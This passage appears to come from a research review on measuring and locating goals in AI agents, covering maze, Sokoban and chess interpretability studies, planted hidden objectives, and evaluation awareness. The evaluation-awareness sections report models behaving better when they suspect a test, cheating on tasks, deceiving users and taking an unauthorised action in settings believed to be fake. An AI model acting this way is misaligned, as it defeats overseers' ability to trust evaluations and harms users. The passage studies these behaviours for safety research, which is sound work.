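In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. They showed the model a small maze as a grid of text symbols and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time.

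In the first version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. The second version had the key but no door. The third had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. A matched control used the same maze without the key. Arghal and colleagues ran each version about 100 times.

| | Key and door | Key, no door | Two paths, one with a key | Two paths, no key |
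|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Took the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

Removing the door cut the rate at which the model took the key from 100% to 17%, so the key was mostly a means. This doesn't explain why the model still sometimes took the key when there was no door. Arghal and colleagues also report that, without the door, 75% of the non-optimal moves were towards the key.

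Fewer than 3% of moves were non-optimal, so moves of this kind made up only about 2% of the total. A wrong turn can also bring the model closer to a key by accident, especially if the key lies away from the goal. Measuring how often this happens requires running the same maze without the key, but Arghal and colleagues used a matched control only for the two-path version.

In the two-path version, the routes with and without the key were equally good, so the test could show at most a preference between them. The model took the key 67.3% of the time, compared with the 50% we might expect if it had no preference, but it may have favoured that side of the maze anyway. The control could settle this by showing how often the model took the same path without a key there. Arghal and colleagues instead report that the squares visited with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average. Since the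 model chose its moves partly at random, two runs without a key would also have differed. The gap in success rates, 71.4% against 75.5%, is small enough to be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with its instructions. But their prompt, which was the same in every version, explained how keys open doors, included an example maze with both, and stressed that the key must come first, so the model may instead have taken the key as a precaution. If so, removing the door did not fully remove the key's apparent usefulness, the same problem as incomplete devaluation in animals.

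Further experiments could separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model expects the key to be useful | It ignores the key once the prompt says that there are no doors |
| Any unusual object distracts it | A stone in the same place attracts it just as much |
| It associates keys with progress | The same object attracts it less under another name |
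| It pursues the key for its own sake | It makes a long detour for a key that it correctly describes as useless |

The last two explanations are compatible, because a model could come to pursue keys for their own sake through an association learned in training. The experiments limited how much the model reasoned before each move, and more reasoning might reduce its attraction to keys. We also don't know which components produce this attraction, because the study used activation patching only on mazes without keys.

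### Good behaviour when the test is hidden

The same question applies to good behaviour. A language model might refuse a dangerous request to prevent harm, or to pass what it recognises as a safety test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and it can appear in what the model writes or only in its activations.

Evaluation awareness has already made some tests hard to use. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained that the model had often stated that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

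A removal test for good behaviour suppresses the model's internal representation of being evaluated, then checks whether the behaviour continues. To see whether this could work, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, built a model for which they already knew the correct result. They first trained it on documents saying that it adds type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. They then reinforced its use of type hints in evaluation settings.

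When Hua and colleagues subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the model wrote code in tests as it would in ordinary use. They had found this direction in the original model, before the extra training, so the method did not depend on knowing what the training would add. But the training had deliberately tied type hints to evaluations, and using type hints is a much simpler behaviour than avoiding harm.

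Anthropic applied the method to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026. The procedure in the system card, the report that accompanies a model's release, was as follows:

1. Write pairs of similar prompts, in which an agent recognises a test in one prompt but not in the other.
2. Record the model's activations on both prompts and subtract one set from the other, which gives a direction at each layer.
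3. Push the activations away from this direction while the model goes through simulated scenarios designed to reveal misconduct.
4. Compare its behaviour with that of the unaltered model.

Anthropic repeated this with a direction for having the model's output monitored and another for the model behaving differently when observed. As a control, it used directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to monitoring or observation, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving.

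Suppressing each of the three directions made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model rose most. Deception of users and cooperation with harmful operator instructions rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

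Some, but not most, of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on evaluation awareness. But the average may understate this dependence. Anthropic found clear signs of evaluation awareness in only 7.6% of the final model's turns in these scenarios, so on most turns there may have been little awareness to suppress.

### Side effects of the suppression

To avoid disturbing the rest of the model, Anthropic set the strength of the suppression at about a tenth of the typical size of the activations, roughly the most it could use without producing garbled or otherwise unusual text. Suppressing unrelated directions had smaller effects or no statistically significant ones, so the increase in misbehaviour probably did not come from disturbing the model in general.

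These controls do not rule out a more specific disturbance. The direction that represents suspicion of a test could also represent suspicion that the user is lying or planning harm. Suppressing it would then make the model more trusting and so more likely to cooperate with misuse, even if it had never behaved well just to pass a test. The suppression would have changed more than the tester intended, as a poor baseline does in an ablation. A better control would suppress distrust of the user separately and compare the results.

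It is also uncertain how well such directions capture evaluation awareness. When Anthropic used a similar direction as a detector, the detector was noisy and agreed only weakly with a second method, which turns activations into written descriptions.

Evaluation awareness does not always improve behaviour. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), written descriptions of the activations suggest that an early version sometimes recognised a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In other cases, it apparently believed the setting was fake and went ahead with an unauthorised action. Believing that a setting is fake can make a model less careful, so removing that belief could improve its behaviour. This may help explain why *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which suppressed and strengthened test awareness in several models with public weights,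 found effects that differed in direction as well as size.

### Changing the prompt instead

Researchers can also change what a model is told rather than its activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without the opening line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

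| | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

On this task, Fable 5.2's honesty depended heavily on being told about the test, while Fable 5.1's barely did. The result is tentative, as peralice acknowledges, because it comes from a few days' work on a single task. The line about the test may also have worked partly as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. A control could check this by stating that cheating is unwelcome without mentioning a test.

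The reverse experiment would remove cues from the prompt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions to reflect on one's own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models. Removing cues avoids unnatural activations, but those instructions may affect behaviour in other ways.

Measuring how often models recognise tests cannot replace these experiments. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached Anthropic's threshold for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A transcript reaches the threshold when an AI judge thinks the awareness shaped a choice the model made. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

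Even if a model's belief that it is being tested were fully suppressed, its remaining good behaviour could still be a habit. The animal experiments suggest a second check, which is to remove the harm instead of the belief. A model that refuses because of the harm should comply when a request sounds dangerous but is harmless, whereas one that refuses out of habit would react to the wording and refuse anyway. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, which is some evidence that its refusals are more than a reflex triggered by the topic.

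## Finding the circuitry behind goal-directed behaviour

Behavioural tests can show what an agent pursues, but not which of its components make it do so. An ablation that stops the agent from reaching its goal doesn't show this either. The ablated component may represent the goal, or it may carry information about where the goal is, compute the next move, or do something the agent needs for every task.

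*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a study of models that infer other agents' goals, sets a stricter standard. Changing the part of the model that represents desires must change the predicted goals coherently and selectively. The same standard suits a search for an agent's own goals. The shared task that Arad and colleagues describe has separate tracks for finding the components behind a behaviour and for finding where a network represents a particular variable, and a search for a goal has to do the second.

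### Goal, place and turn

Suppose an agent stands at a junction with a red square on one side and a blue square on the other. Its instructions say which square to reach. It has three components:

- Place = 1 if the red square is on the right, and −1 if it is on the left
- Goal = 1 if the instructions say red, and −1 if they say blue
- Turn = Place × Goal

The agent goes right if Turn is 1 and left if Turn is −1. Setting any of the three components to 0 makes Turn 0 and leaves the agent with no preference, so a removal test gives them all the same score.

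We can distinguish the three components by swapping their values between runs. We first record a run in which the agent heads for a red square on the right, so all three components are 1. We then insert one recorded value at a time into runs where the instructed colour is blue.

| Inserted value | Red square on the right | Red square on the left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes left, to blue | Goes right, to blue |
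| Place | Goes left, to blue | Goes left, to red |
| Goal | Goes right, to red | Goes left, to red |
| Turn | Goes right, to red | Goes right, to blue |

Only Goal takes the agent to the red square in both layouts. A researcher who tested only one layout could easily mistake Turn or Place for the goal.

However, swapping cannot reveal the goal of an agent that has only ever had one, because no two runs would differ in the goal. Such an agent needs no component that varies with the goal. For example, an agent that always heads for red could use Turn = Place, and its goal would then lie in the weights that connect the two.

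### Cheese in a maze

An early attempt to find a goal inside a trained network used a maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined 128 channels about halfway through this network, each a grid of activations that corresponds to positions in the maze. By inspection, they found eleven channels that tracked the cheese. They replaced these channels' values with values from other mazes, and checked the network's preferred move at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same position. Setting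 one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the results fit Place at least as well as Goal. The channels give the network the cheese's location, which it would also need to avoid the cheese. They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made moves towards the cheese much less likely, but they found that this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

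Adding the cheese vector did not change how often the network chose those moves. A similar vector for the top right corner showed the opposite pattern, since adding it drew the network to the corner but subtracting it did not keep the network away. Tests of sufficiency (adding a representation) and tests of necessity (removing it) therefore cannot replace each other.

The network must also have had other ways of tracking the cheese, because editing all eleven channels steered it less reliably than moving the cheese itself. Removing only the known channels would therefore understate how much the network depends on the cheese's location.

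### Plans in Sokoban

Later studies looked for plans in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that, for each square, their agent represents the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations. The probes predicted both directions far better than similar probes given only the board. The predictions also improved when the agent had extra time before its first move, as one would expect if it was refining a plan.

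A probe can show that information is present without showing that the agent uses it. To test whether the agent used it, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The probes had learned a direction in activation space for each possible answer. The researchers added the direction for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the direction for the move they wanted at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random vectors of similar size.

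| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels, made from 25 original designs by rotation and reflection, and averages five sets of vectors. Success rates varied widely among the sets of random vectors. Their standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points for the agent's route in layer 3, so at least one set must have worked quite often there. A strong disturbance on the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The results for the box's route in layer 3 are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

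These interventions show that adding the representation is enough to change the agent's route. But an intervention counted as a success only if the agent still pushed every box onto a target. The representation therefore resembles Turn more than Goal, because changing it changes the agent's plan but not its goal.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tested necessity in another agent with the same kind of architecture. They identified 59 channels that store planned moves. They then erased what these channels had retained from earlier steps but let them recompute their values from the current board, which kept the activations closer to normal. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 channels chosen at random from the 59, so the number of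 channels disturbed does not alone explain the difference.

Editing these channels directly also worked better than using probes. For the agent's own movements, direct editing changed the next action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

They also worked out how the agent builds a plan. Fixed weights start paths at the boxes and the targets and extend them square by square, while negative activations at obstacles cut off paths that don't work. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these activations also serve as a learned value function, a measure of how good each move is, which makes the agent a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They found no separate component that represents the goal of getting boxes onto targets.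 That goal seems to lie mostly in the weights that start paths at the targets, where swapping activations cannot detect it.

### Look-ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network does this without searching through future positions. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, then patched activations from it into the original run, one square at a time.

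Patching the square where the player's second move would end reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect from patching any unrelated square averaged only 0.55. One attention head in layer 12 carried information from the second move's square back to the square of the first move. Zeroing the single attention weight for this connection had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights.

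*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended these results to the fifth and seventh moves of a sequence, counting both players' moves. The importance of the squares involved in those later moves depended heavily on the type of puzzle, and the seventh move seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

A working look-ahead mechanism does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the network's final output was a different move. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, and in 61.6% of them the same attention weight mattered more than the head's other 4,095 combined.

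Late layers tended to favour safer moves, while most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. This supports the idea that a preference for safety had overridden them, but with the same steering the network also solved 34.4% of the general-collection puzzles that no layer had solved before. The steering may therefore also make the network favour bold moves in general, which helps in puzzles that reward them.

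A removal test can make a useful component look harmful, as the network's last layer shows. In a tournament between the layers, reading the move one layer early cut the network's rating from 2268 to 1670. On the 8,648 puzzles, though, reading it early often gives a better answer, so the last layer seems to work against winning. A component can make the right move less likely in unusual positions because it does something useful in ordinary ones.

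### Patching GPT-OSS-20B

Arghal and colleagues looked for similar information in GPT-OSS-20B, the model that sometimes collected a useless key. In these tests, the model only had to reach a goal square on a grid written out as text. A probe reading activations from the middle of the network identified the contents of about 70% of squares, which is again information about Place. The probe almost always labelled the goal square correctly but often gave nearby squares the same label.

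To test whether the model used such information, they made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent. The grids in each pair shared no optimal move, and the model had chosen an optimal move on both. They then patched the residual stream from one run into the other at one of four sites: all the tokens of the grid, only the tokens of the changed squares, the boundary just before the model's reasoning, or the boundary just after it.

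| Patch | Result |
|---|---|
| Layer 7, 15 or 23 alone | Action changed in 0 of 456 runs |
| All layers at once | Action always changed |
| Control: both grids call for the same action | Action stayed the same in 144 of 144 runs |

Arghal and colleagues report that patching all layers worked only at the grid tokens or the token just before the action.

The first result does not show that these layers lack information about the goal. By the time a patch reaches the grid tokens at layer 15, other tokens may already have copied what they need from earlier layers. After the reasoning, the decision is also available in the model's own text, and Arghal and colleagues note that the action is almost certain by then. If they numbered the model's 24 layers from zero and patched each layer's output, layer 23 is an especially weak test, because it is the last layer and a change to a grid token there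 could not affect the action. They also counted only changes in the chosen action, so they would have missed any loss of confidence that left the action unchanged.

The second result was almost guaranteed. Replacing the grid tokens' values with the other run's at every layer gives the rest of the model the other grid. Doing the same to the token just before the action copies the other run's answer directly, because the patch includes the last layer, from which the model computes its answer. Neither patch narrows down where the model represents the goal. The control shows that patching does not simply scramble the model, but both grids in the control call for the same action, so it can't be used to locate anything either.

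The same model responds to narrower edits in other settings. *The Point of No Return* (2026) chose attention heads involved in deception in one setting and replaced their values with those from honest runs. This scored 77.3% in GPT-OSS-20B on the paper's measure of suppressing deception in new settings, compared with 50.6% for a shuffled control. The high control score means much of the effect did not depend on the honest content, but the result still suggests that changing several chosen heads together can work where changing one whole layer did not. For the grids, a useful next experiment would patch several consecutive layers at a time and measure the probability of each action.

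### Objectives that researchers planted

Nobody knew beforehand where these networks represented their goals, or whether they had a separate component for them, so researchers could not check the findings. Some therefore train a model to have a hidden objective and test whether a method can find it.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The objectives concerned a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody god. The method for finding them has three steps:

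1. Train one sparse dictionary of features on four other models together.
2. Use it to reconstruct the activations of the model under study.
3. Train a second dictionary on whatever the first could not reconstruct.

Since the other models lacked the planted objective, its traces should end up in the second dictionary. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six test runs. Intervening on the second dictionary's features reduced the planted behaviour to zero for all six combinations of model and objective. Two older methods that Wu and Che tried on Mistral failed to do this.

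This is good evidence that the method can find what distinguishes one model from the others. But the researchers knew only which objective they had planted, not which components had learned it, so they could check a feature's content but not its location. A feature for the topic could also pass the test, because a model that cannot represent the dessert brand cannot promote it. The matched controls showed none of the planted behaviour before or after the intervention. Since that rate could not fall, it would not have revealed damage to other abilities. The method also depends on the objective being unusual, because a goal shared by all five models, such as pleasing the user, would probably end up in the first dictionary.

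Planted objectives may also be easier to find than natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with a planted objective should show the target behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce natural text and activations. According to its survey, Marks and colleagues' 2025 audit of a hidden objective reported only how often the target behaviour occurred.

### Shared and opposing components

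A component that supports competence in general can look like a goal component, because removing it stops goal-directed behaviour along with everything else. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found this in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one layer, the head with the largest ablation effect had a specificity score of only about 0.3, compared with 8 to 12 for two other heads. Even those two were about equally active in all three kinds of sycophancy studied.

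The sign of an effect can also depend on the objective being measured. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examined models that score responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Neurons that supported one objective hindered performance on the other. Ablating them also moved the scores of both good and bad responses towards zero, which suggests that part of the damage was a general loss of confidence.

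### Testing one candidate

No single test rules out all these alternatives, but a sequence of tests can. Suppose a language model is the agent at the junction. Its instructions say blue, and it prefers the correct turn by a logit difference of 4. A researcher suspects that one attention head tells later components which square to reach. With invented results, the tests might go as follows:

1. Remove the head alone, by replacing its output with its average over runs with both goals. The preference falls only to 3.8, so the head hardly seems to matter.
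2. Remove it again, but freeze the later heads that might be backups. The preference falls to 2.5. The components that choose the turn must stay free to respond, because a goal component works through them.
3. Ablate the likely backups first, as in conditional co-ablation. This lowers the preference to 3.7, and removing the head as well lowers it to 0.9. The head's effect has grown from 0.2 to 2.8.
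4. Swap in the head's output from a run with the red goal. The preference for blue falls to 1, which is not enough to change the action. When the researcher swaps the backups too, the agent goes to the red square in both layouts.
5. Change the goal but keep the colour word, by telling the agent to reach the square that is not red. The head's output now matches its output in other runs with the blue goal, so the head does not simply copy the word "red".
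6. Check unrelated abilities with the head and its backups removed. The agent can still describe the grid and find its way to a square when there is only one.

Together, these results would be good evidence that the head and its backups carry the information about which square to reach. The fourth step also shows how a test that counts only changed actions could have missed a real effect. The researcher should check that the swaps do not create unnatural states, since *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that many kinds of intervention do.

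Other results would point to other explanations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Removal has no effect, even without the likely backups | The head is not involved, or it has backups that nobody has found |
| Removal strengthens the preference for the correct square | The head opposes the goal, and swaps should also have the opposite effect |
| The swap always produces the same turn | The head carries the plan |
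| The swap matters only when the squares have changed places | The head carries their location |
| The head's output follows the colour word, whatever the instructions ask for | The head passes on a word |
| Removal matters, but swaps between goals do not | The task needs the head, but the head does not carry the choice of goal |
| Removal also harms unrelated tasks | The head supports competence in general |

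A head that passes every test may still only relay a goal that an earlier component computed from the instructions. The tests also cannot show whether the agent pursues the blue square for its own sake.

### Does an agent contain its goals?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such a search can succeed. They argue that goals are part of how observers describe an agent, so nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. When a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three. Different networks, or different parts of one network, may implement the same goal in unrelated ways. Part of a goal can also lie outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow.

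To support the argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and the researchers conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

The experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion. Two networks can behave identically but have different weights, for example because their hidden units are in a different order, and a probe that reads raw weights has to handle these differences. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe the networks as linear. Multiplying the weights of a linear network's layers together gives its boundary between the two classes, which should usually reveal the task. They acknowledge that the failure might be due to the probes.

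The tests above examine what a particular component does in a particular network. They do not need a universal goal detector, which is what the argument about different implementations counts against. The argument about vague goals is stronger. Swapping red for blue shows that a component distinguishes those two goals, but not whether the agent is after this red square or anything red. More contrasts, such as a red circle, can narrow this down but will never exclude every alternative. Claims about goals, like other claims about importance, are therefore relative to a contrast.

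Experiments also support the point about external goals. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) found evidence of mechanisms that contributed to deceptive behaviour, but could not fully determine where the deceptive objective came from. The prompt might have supplied it, the model might have learned it in training, or the software around the model might have maintained it. If the software repeats the goal at every step, ablating one component may have little effect, because the model can read the goal again.

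Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations. This approach does not require defining a goal or finding one inside the network. But a model that detects a simulation may behave differently in it.
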